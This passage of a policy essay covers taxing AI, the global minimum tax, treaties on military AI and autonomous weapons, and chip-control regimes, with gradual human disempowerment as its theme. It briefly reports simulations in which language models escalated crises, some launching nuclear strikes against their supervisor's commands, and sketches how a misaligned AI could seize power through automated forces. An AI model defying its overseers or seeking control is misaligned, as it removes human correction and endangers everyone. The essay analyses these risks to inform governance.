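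| 10 per cent tax charged | Models stay in Ireland | Models move abroad | Company's gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where models run | Ireland gets $100 million | Nobody gets anything | $60 million |
| Where people use them | Argentina gets $100 million | Argentina gets $100 million | −$40 million |

In the first case Ireland can't charge more than 4 per cent without losing the data centre. An agreement among all the countries that host data centres would solve that problem, but Argentina would still get nothing. In the second case Argentina needs nobody's permission, and the company can't avoid the tax by moving its computers. The European Union already does this with digital services sold to consumers, charging value added tax where the customer lives.

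The method works less well for businesses. A bank could buy its AI through a foreign subsidiary, or move the department that uses it. It could also avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips. Such a register would probably miss small clusters, and a tax on purchased tokens would give companies a new reason to build them.

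Retaliation is a bigger obstacle to a tax on foreign AI. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and in June 2025 Canada dropped its digital tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues argue that a coalition of countries, including the EU, would be harder to pressure than a single country.

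### A 15 per cent minimum

The global minimum tax is a good test of that answer. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, led the negotiations.

The tax is designed so that countries gain much less by staying out. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. That country can collect the further €10 million needed to bring the rate to 15 per cent. If it doesn't, the group's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that refuses to join therefore lets other countries collect revenue it could have kept. Ireland, which built much of its economy on low company taxes,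 has joined. It expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

More than 60 countries and territories apply the global minimum tax. Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses* reports that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's company taxes. The OECD had earlier forecast an eventual gain of $155 billion to $192 billion a year.

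In January 2026 American multinationals got most of what they wanted on the global minimum tax. The Trump administration had demanded an exemption, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports, and Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American firms. All 147 jurisdictions in the negotiations accepted a "side by side" arrangement, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents as a landmark of cooperation. American groups are now exempt from both a foreign parent country's rules and the backstop for other countries. They still owe the top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders, as the accountancy firm EY (2026) explains.

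The minimum tax has survived the exemption. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives the OECD's latest estimate of its revenue, which allows for the exemption, as $91 billion to $155 billion a year. But the exemption covers many of the companies whose profits matter most for taxing AI. Retail Banker International reports that China and India are also either exempt or have not followed through on their commitments. A coalition could probably tax AI sold within its own borders, but the minimum tax gives less reason to think it could tax the profits that American and Chinese developers earn elsewhere.

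### Countries that mostly buy AI

Irwin and colleagues argue that taxing AI where people use it would reduce global inequality, because countries without AI companies would get a share of the revenue. But each country's share would be proportional to its spending on AI, which leaves out countries whose main loss is work they did for customers abroad.

Call centres and other outsourced services employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and earned about $38 billion in 2024. If the country lost a quarter of that business to AI, it would earn $9.5 billion less a year. A 10 per cent tax on AI would raise that much only if people in the Philippines spent $95 billion on AI, about a fifth of the country's national income. American banks that replaced Filipino staff with AI would use it in the United States, so any tax on it would go to the American government.

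Compensating the Philippines would require other governments to hand over money, which is much harder to agree on than letting each government tax customers in its own country. The OECD talks once included a plan to move part of the taxing rights over about 100 of the largest companies to the countries where their customers are. Negotiators published a treaty text in October 2023, but governments never opened it for signature. Even that plan would not have helped the Philippines much, because it was also based on where customers are. Talks on a separate tax convention continue at the United Nations. In November 2026 the campaign group Tax Justice Network, in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it*, accused the EU and Britain of opposing a change that would bring them money.

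### Whether such taxes deter useful technology

The standard economic argument against taxing machines comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should let companies produce as efficiently as they can and tax what people consume or earn. A tax on a company's tools makes everything it produces more expensive and leaves less to share out. The token tax's exemption for business use follows this advice, which is why the tax does so little to slow the replacement of workers.

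The advice has exceptions. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) found that a tax on robots can be justified while workers who trained for routine jobs are too far into their careers to change, and that it should end once they retire. This finding supports slowing a transition, but it depends on later generations being able to find other work. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that the United States tax system already favours machines, with effective taxes above 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment and software. If so, a modest tax on automation would correct an existing distortion.

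The harm the tax does depends on its rate. Suppose that people would spend $100 billion on AI without a tax, and that each 1 per cent added to the price reduces use by 1 per cent of the original amount. A 10 per cent tax raises $9 billion and destroys about $0.5 billion of value, because people give up uses that were worth more than they cost but less than the taxed price. A 50 per cent tax raises $25 billion and destroys $12.5 billion. The loss grows with the square of the rate, so a low tax for revenue does little harm, while one high enough to keep the claims clerk in work would do serious damage. Part of that damage might be worth accepting to preserve people's influence, but a tax office can't tell which jobs give people influence.

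Irwin and colleagues would wait to charge the tax until AI's profits or its effect on growth became very large. They also want governments to pass the law early, while they still have an incentive to look after people. A parliament could do both by enacting the tax now and setting a threshold at which it starts, although a later parliament could change the threshold.

The global minimum tax offers some evidence of how a coordinated tax affects investment. Hugger, O’Reilly and Contreras (2026), in *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, compared multinational groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Tax rates rose for the groups that had to pay, but the study found no significant fall in their investment or employment. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, considers this conclusion premature. Michel, of the Cato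 Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies other research on taxes and investment and expects investment to fall by about 8 per cent. The first year's results do not support the claim that a coordinated tax immediately drives investment away, but one year is too short to settle the matter, and groups near the threshold may not behave like the much larger companies that sell AI.

### Living on payments from the state

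Even if taxes on AI raised enough to replace lost wages, Kulveit's objection that redistribution leaves people dependent on the state would still apply. Irwin and colleagues share this worry and also compare a government funded by AI to one funded by oil. But their remedy is also a tax on AI, so the revenue would come from much the same source. Taxing consumers gives the government a reason to want people to have money to spend, but only if that money doesn't come from the government itself. A state that pays someone $100 and collects $10 when they spend it on AI is still $90 worse off.

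Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, has faced this danger on a small scale. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend, and residents got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised the full amount, but the legislature mostly kept paying less. Although the dividend was popular and Alaska is a democracy, the amount came to be negotiated every year.

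Pensioners are the best counterexample. In many democracies they live largely on state payments, produce little, and have more influence than the young because they vote in large numbers. Oil does not always corrupt governments either. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce dictatorship, although other political scientists dispute this. But pensioners live among workers whose taxes fund the state, and Norway still taxes wages heavily, so neither case shows how much influence voters would keep if hardly anyone worked.

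The objection is therefore stronger as an argument about how to redistribute than about whether to, since people who lost their wages and got nothing would be weaker still. Shares that people own outright are harder to take away than a yearly payment, and a constitutional right is harder to remove than a line in a budget. An international standard could add a little protection. The ILO's 1952 social security convention sets minimum benefits, including unemployment pay of at least 45 per cent of a standard worker's previous wage. More than 60 countries have ratified it, but they can choose which kinds of benefit to be bound by, and many have left out unemployment. The United States and China have not ratified it.

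## Restraint in automating armed forces

A government that could pay for everything by taxing AI would still need people to carry its weapons, and whether those people obey has sometimes decided who ruled. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, the opposition gathered in the Russian parliament building. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm it, an order that obedient drones would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

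Automated forces would also give a misaligned AI the opportunity to seize control. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI needs people until they have built it enough robots. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely AI-based military effectively controls the country. That could be the AI itself, a general planning a coup, or a president who refuses to leave office.

Soldiers have also used their independence to overthrow elected governments and to massacre civilians against orders, so its value depends on who gives the orders.

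*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes gradual disempowerment and escalation among the military risks that arms control should address. It cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Current models may behave differently, but these results are a good reason to want a person in charge.

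### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, so both governments publicly accepted it.

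The leaders conceded little by making this promise, since the United States already had such a policy and few leaders would want to give up this decision. The promise resembles the case in the two-country model in which each country restrains itself whatever its rival does. That may be why the leaders could agree without defining human control or providing for inspections and penalties.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, while a president with a few minutes to choose remained formally in control. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for using AI to speed up commanders' decisions includes nuclear command and communications.

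In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the 2024 statement would allow an AI to do his job.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

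Bessent's phrases describe different rules. If a person must take part in every decision, an army cannot let a drone choose its own target. If a person only has to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive and let drones choose targets for the next month. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major".

SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the White House says the two leaders agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The term makes their understanding harder to interpret, because the image-recognition software that guides a drone is not superintelligent in the usual sense.

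China's account contains much less. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article did not mention weapons or an agreement on military AI, and it attributed no remark about AI to Trump. Official summaries leave out a great deal, so these omissions are weak evidence against Bessent's account. But they mean China has not publicly accepted the rule Bessent described.

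By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" without naming any checks or penalties. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to establish in September might supply some of these details. Still, the understanding is some progress, because in February 2026 both governments had declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

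### Two more years in Geneva

The widest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties have already restricted weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a summary of these elements by the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. His summary did not mention countries inspecting one another or penalties for governments that break the rules.

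The description of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons the rules would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon that waits for a person to select the target would presumably fall outside this description, even if the person gives the choice little thought.

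On 21 November 2026, the parties gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

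Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A treaty written that way would let every government judge its own compliance. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for two further limits on autonomous weapons in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An autonomous weapon might not notice that a bus that carried soldiers yesterday is carrying civilians today. The second would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

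The ban on targeting people might do more against gradual disempowerment than anything now in the text. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons that target people could also end up in law enforcement. The convention applies only to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots, so a ban on use alone would not bind the police. The ICRC's wording would also prohibit developing these weapons, which could keep police from getting them.

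Countries that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia, which suggests that countries may abandon restraint if a hostile neighbour does not match it.

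### Why armies automate anyway

In 2024 Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Such a branch can keep people in charge of every strike, but its commanders' careers and budgets depend on drones, so they are unlikely to welcome strict limits on what the drones may do.

The war in Ukraine has shown the military appeal of autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, whereas a drone that steers itself over the last stretch doesn't need the link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Using the middle of each range, an army would need

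1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7

drones for each hit without it, and

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3

with it. A country defending itself against a larger neighbour would give up a great deal by refusing such an improvement.

Autonomy also saves soldiers' lives, which matters most to governments that have to answer to voters. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians too. That is possible, since a machine does not panic or seek revenge, but it depends on how well the weapon recognises civilians and what its commanders tell it to do.

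Because of these advantages, automating front-line drones is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than automating nuclear decisions is, so rivals who promise restraint need some way to detect violations.

### A person with six seconds

Suppose that each drone in a swarm proposes a new target every ten minutes and cannot fire without an operator's approval. An operator who supervises n drones has 600 ÷ n seconds for each proposal:

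| Drones per operator | Time for each proposal | Operators needed for 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 200 |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 50 |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 10 |

A person is involved in every strike in all four rows, but with 100 drones the operator can do little more than glance at a picture and press a button.

Real cases may already resemble the lower rows. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Israel's military disputed the account, saying the system was a database for cross-checking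 intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently. Even if the officers' description is accurate, their procedure would have satisfied a rule requiring human involvement.

The number of people required also matters for political influence. Suppose that only one soldier in a hundred would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler with a garrison of 1,000 can count on ten, too few to clear a large square with rifles. If each could operate 100 drones, ten would be enough. Requiring a human operator would not protect the crowd, because the ruler could choose those ten as the operators.

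A stricter rule could limit the number of weapons per operator or set a minimum time for each decision. With a limit of five drones per operator, a force of 1,000 drones would need 200 people willing to use them. The limit would also make the force much more expensive, and jamming could still cut operators off from their drones.

Some defensive weapons can't wait for a person at all. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away arrives in

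25,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 36 seconds.

Navies have used guns with automatic modes against incoming missiles for decades. The crew controls the gun beforehand by deciding when to switch it on and which direction it covers. The ICRC has long recommended similar limits on autonomous weapons generally, covering the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Such limits would make more sense for fast weapons than requiring a person to approve each shot.

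A rule about human involvement would probably work best for decisions that leave time to think, such as launching an offensive or sending armed units into a city. Governments could also accept strict limits on automating domestic forces with less military disadvantage, because those forces don't normally face radio jamming or missile attacks.

### A violation that leaves no trace

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that nuclear inspections rest on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat. They see no equivalent for AI. Methods for working out what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would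 accept.

A supervised drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera, chip and explosive. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before crashing into a target. Depending on the mission, the same munition may wait for human authorisation or act on the AI's decision. Inspectors could read all its software and still not know what the army would install later.

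A country could break out of an agreement limiting military autonomy very quickly, because one update could make thousands of drones autonomous, whereas a country that abandons a cap on training compute still needs time to train a new model. A limit on autonomy might therefore reduce accidents and bad habits in peacetime but offer little protection once a serious war began.

Armies also have good reasons to hide their software. An enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could build better decoys or disguise real tanks. But inspectors might need to see that same code to check whether the drone can choose targets on its own.

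Governments do not agree on how to define autonomous weapons. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identified this as one of the main disputes in Geneva, along with how to ensure human control. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition whose criteria included that nobody can stop the weapon after launch and that it learns in ways beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most existing systems. They would instead apply extra oversight to any system that helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force and depends on AI with risks such as misidentifying targets. This would apply whether or not a person supervises the system, so a regulator wouldn't have to know which mode a drone was in. But the definition would cover so many weapons that it could support testing requirements more easily than a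 ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and whether an activity violates it depends largely on the activity's purpose, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections would also apply to inspections of autonomous weapons.

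Most armies lost little by renouncing biological weapons, which are hard to aim and slow to act. Autonomous drones are harder to give up in this respect because they are useful in ordinary battles. But their use is easier to detect, since armies have to use drones in the open, where they leave wreckage and witnesses, while a secret stock of germs can go unnoticed for decades.

### Counting drones and the people who fly them

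Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree to keep their military capabilities at roughly the present level, which would rule out a massive build-up of drones. They think this would be relatively easy to verify, even without special chips. But they warn that a country might quickly convert a large civilian drone fleet to military use, and that better AI might strengthen an army without new machines, for example through cyberattacks or superior tactics.

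Large uncrewed systems would be much easier to count than small drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several large systems, including the American Orca submarine and a Chinese patrol ship, the JARI-USV-A. Satellites could count many ships and aircraft of this size at their bases, as they do with bombers. Small drones would be harder to count partly because there are so many of them. Ukraine alone made around two million drones in 2024, while the START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 1,600 nuclear missiles and bombers.

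Inspectors could also count people. If an army doubled its drone fleet while halving its number of operators, each operator would have to supervise four times as many drones. Payrolls and training records would provide some evidence of such a change. But as with benefits offices, staff numbers show only that people are available, and the army could still leave them out of the decisions.

### Logs after an incident

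A weapon's control system could record each strike, including the time, the software version, the target the AI proposed and who approved it. The army could compute a fingerprint of each day's log and deposit it with a neutral body, so that any later tampering could be detected. Cankaya and colleagues use the same kind of fingerprint in their device for data centres. After a disputed strike, investigators would ask for the relevant entries and check them against the deposited fingerprint.

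This would show that nobody had changed the log since the deposit, but not that the log was accurate. A program could enter an officer's name beside every strike, and a government could refuse to hand over the entries.

Logs would be most useful after accidental clashes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous system on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The government that deployed it would have a strong reason to prove that no commander had ordered the shooting, and its rival would have reason to want that proof. The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August 2026 already required weapons to be traceable and explainable, which would be difficult without logs of some kind.

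Captured weapons provide evidence that their owner can't withhold. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone able to search for and select its own targets contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots. An entry-level model costs about $250, and roughly 60 of them would match the top speed of one H100. Finding one in a drone shows that the drone could run software that selects targets, but not that it was choosing its own target when it crashed. A compute agreement would have little effect on weapons like this, because their computers are far too small for inspectors to track.

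### Guarantees inside the weapon

Aarne and Petrie's most direct proposal is to put the flexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor designed for data centres, inside military drones. States could then show one another that their drones require a human in the loop in some sense or respect certain laws of war. For instance, the processor might block an attack unless it received a fresh authorisation signed with an operator's secret key.

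If the device only reported on the drone's settings, its owner could stop the reports and break the promise at any moment. Aarne and Petrie think such an arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. A device that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but they call this idea "quite speculative" and leave several problems open. Engineers would have to turn a legal commitment into a rule that a chip can check, and prevent an army from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war broke out. Other countries would need to confirm that the device was properly installed without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

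Another weakness of a secret key is that it doesn't show whether a person or a program is using it. An army could give the operator's key to a program that approved every target, and the processor would accept the program's signature. The device would also block attacks whenever jamming cut the link to the operator, so soldiers at the front would have a strong motive to remove it.

Civilian drones would also need some protection against military use. Aarne and Petrie consider a chip that locks itself if used in a weapon, but they doubt it could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or dropping bombs. They also consider training AI-controlled drones to refuse offensive missions, but describe this as among the most speculative ideas in their report.

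Hardware guarantees might be easier to introduce within a country than between rivals. Aarne and Petrie note that such guarantees could help preserve the proper chain of command, including democratic, civilian control of the military. A parliament could require that armed drones operate on home soil only if a military commander and a judge each authorise it with a different key. No foreign government would have to inspect the drones. The rule would make a coup harder for a general or a misaligned AI, but how well it protected against a president would depend on who appointed the judge and who could replace the chips.

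## Whether one regime could cover both

The same guarantee processor could in principle check a training run in a data centre and an authorisation code in a drone, so some of the technology for verifying a compute agreement might also serve an integration agreement. It is less clear that the two agreements could share a treaty or an institution. Governments could try to stop AI altogether, or give one body control over chips and the conditions on their use. They could also write a framework treaty with separate protocols, or negotiate separate agreements and accept the gaps between them.

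### Dismantling the chip industry

David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. They would shut down TSMC's most advanced production and ASML's manufacture of the machines it depends on. If necessary, they would also shut down suppliers further up the chain, such as the North Carolina mines that produce very pure quartz for the chip industry. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately.

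Krueger presents this as a way to avoid choosing between letting anyone use AI that could help make biological weapons and having governments monitor everyone's use of it. If hardly any capable chips existed, governments would have much less to monitor.

The plan also addresses gradual disempowerment, because removing chips would stop most existing models, which the MIRI draft leaves running. A bank that had automated its back office would need clerks again. Cheating would also take longer. Under the MIRI draft, a government that took over a registered site with 100,000 chips could exceed the training cap in about three hours. A government that had given up its chips would first have to rebuild factories, and Krueger points out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip.

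Buying back the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would cost $450 billion at $30,000 each, and the stock has grown since. Investors value TSMC alone at well over $1 trillion. Taiwan would lose its most important industry and perhaps part of its allies' reason to defend it. TSMC's advanced lines also make processors for phones and laptops, so governments would have to close those lines or monitor them permanently.

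Some AI would survive even then, because people can run small open-weight models on a laptop. Suppose one takes 90 seconds to read a benefits claim and draft a decision. It gets through

86,400 ÷ 90 = 960

claims a day, as many as 24 clerks who decide 40 each. The drafts would be worse than a frontier model's, but a government short of money might use them anyway.

Krueger accepts that the ban might have to cover older chips, and that this gets harder the further back it goes. Suppose governments undid ten years of progress. Nvidia's best AI chip of 2016, the P100, is about fifty times slower than an H100. If developers kept tripling the efficiency of their algorithms every year, they would make up a factor of fifty in

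ln 50 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

Their progress would surely slow, since they need chips to test ideas. But the ban would probably still need restrictions on research, the part of the MIRI draft that its authors dislike most.

It is also unclear how the ban would end. Alignment researchers need capable AI systems to study, so the ban would make it harder for them to show that building such systems had become safe. Even if they managed it, gradual disempowerment would still be a danger once the factories reopened, because countries would face the same pressure to automate as before and would not have tried out any rules for resisting it.

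Krueger expects the United States to be the main obstacle, because it leads in AI and is racing hardest. An American government that refuses to pause training is very unlikely to agree to scrap the chips. Krueger replies that governments frightened by an AI disaster might do something worse, such as bombing data centres or introducing mass surveillance. That makes the plan worth preparing, though the plan gets less effective every year as chips and models spread.

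### Conditions on the use of chips

A less drastic option is to leave the chips in place under an international body that controls more than training. Aarne and Petrie describe two versions based on their sealed guarantee processors. In a verification-based agreement, the processors report whether each state is following agreed norms, and states that break them face retaliation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations and accept new rules only if all or most members have signed them. No state could then leave overnight, because it would first have to make its own unrestricted chips.

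Such a body could offer what Aarne and Petrie call balance-of-power guarantees, which keep any one state from getting too far ahead. It might cap the size of training runs or the total number of chips, or expect the leading states to share access to their models. It might also let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use that veto often. The veto is meant to give the weaker side enough leverage to ask the stronger side to slow down.

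These guarantees could help with gradual disempowerment even without inspections of ministries. In the two-country model, a country automates partly to capture its rival's markets and partly to avoid losing its own. If neither side could pull far ahead in AI, both incentives would weaken, and governments would risk less by keeping human officials. But capping what models can do would not be enough because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a country with more chips could still run the same models more widely and gain economically and militarily. The body would also have to limit the number of chips, and the United States would have to accept a smaller lead.

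The body could also use chips as a penalty. If reviewers found that a country's officials were approving AI decisions without reading them, the body could withhold new chips or refuse to renew the licences that existing chips need to run. Integration agreements need a penalty this large because violations are so hard to detect. Chips would not help reveal violations, though, because whether a use is harmful often depends on what people do with the results, which a chip can't detect.

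Aarne and Petrie also model whether states would stay in such an agreement. A simplified version gives the present balance of power a value of 1, winning an AI race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, provided that no catastrophe happens. If r is the risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − r) = 1.125 × (1 − r).

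This is less than 1 whenever r is above about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie get. When r is 5 per cent, it is 1.07, so the state does better by leaving.

The calculation suggests a problem for any regime meant to cover both threats. States stay in the agreement because they fear catastrophe, including catastrophe from misaligned AI. If researchers solved alignment, r would fall, and states might leave just when the integration rules were the main reason to stay. The risk might well fall below the threshold, though not to zero, since it also includes war and deliberate misuse.

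A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" tries to remove the competition between states to automate. The proposal argues that equal AI capabilities would not end this race, because a state that let AI run more of its economy and army would still get ahead. An international organisation would therefore gather most of the world's frontier computing, used for both training and running models, in a few guarded sites. It would monitor what the AI systems did and share the technologies they produced. Countries would get quotas of computing power based partly on population. A country that broke the rules would lose access to the best models first, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general.

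The member states would keep ways to stop the organisation. About 30 per cent of them, or 15 countries in a body of 50, could together switch off computing anywhere in the system. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the sites, which would be located far from cities for that reason.

This is the most complete attempt to deal with both threats in one institution, but the off switch would become more dangerous to use as countries came to rely on AI. If hospitals and power grids ran on the shared sites, 15 governments could paralyse the other 35, and those 15 might hesitate even when they had good reason to act. Countries that kept enough people able to do the work without AI could use the switch more freely. An integration rule would therefore make this design safer, even though the design is partly meant to make such rules possible.

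The route to it is more alarming. Britain, France and other European countries would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would regard as a threat. Their responses could escalate from trade restrictions and cyberattacks to missile strikes. The author hopes other governments would take this as a warning that opens the way to cooperation, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. This doubt seems largely justified, since threatening to strike a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the plan is supposed to prevent.

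### Control in fewer hands

A compute regime moves control of AI from companies and individuals to governments. The MIRI draft would give two governments the final decisions. That may be justified to prevent AI takeover, but gradual disempowerment consists largely of people losing influence over their governments. Duvenaud already worries that citizens may not be allowed AI that works fully in their interest, and a licensing system would make it easy for governments to deny them such AI. A government could automate its own police and refuse an opposition party permission to run a campaign model without breaking any limit on training.

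The exemption for small groups of chips offers some protection. Under the MIRI draft, a party or trade union could own up to 16 H100-equivalents without telling anyone, enough to serve a fair number of staff, but the government would still have thousands of chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several safeguards against the danger. States would put the enforcement devices only in specialised AI chips, never in people's phones or computers. In a verification-based agreement, users would always know what they were revealing and could refuse an illegal demand. Changing the rules would require the consent of many states. If chips needed a licence to run, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so no single government could shut a user down. Some computing might stay permanently available, such as small clusters and models the members had already approved as safe.

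They would also restrict the agreement to genuine threats to international security, and governments could write that limit into national law or even constitutions. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it would probably exclude most of what an integration agreement is for. A rule requiring benefits officials to read their files, for example, has little to do with international security. The permanent permission for approved models causes a similar difficulty. A model that posed no risk of takeover could still replace most of a ministry's staff, and members could not later use the chips to stop it.

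The multi-sovereign proposal has other safeguards. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The proposal's model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority.

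Most of these measures protect states from the organisation or from one another. They do much less to protect citizens whose own government uses its quota so that it no longer needs them. Governments could reduce this problem by sharing the keys within each country. For instance, the chips might reject a new rule unless a member's parliament had signed it as well as its government, though this would help only where parliament is independent of the government.

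The proposal's answer is that power will become concentrated anyway if countries and companies keep racing, and in more dangerous hands. That is a strong argument for some form of control over chips, but a less convincing one for giving the same body authority over how each country governs itself.

### A framework with separate protocols

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether one institution or many should govern AI. A central body has more influence over governments, and small countries can take part more easily when there is only one set of meetings. But it takes a long time to create, may adapt badly afterwards, and lets lobbyists focus on a single institution. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could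 be beneficial, while a bad one might be worse than fragmentation because it would block anything better.

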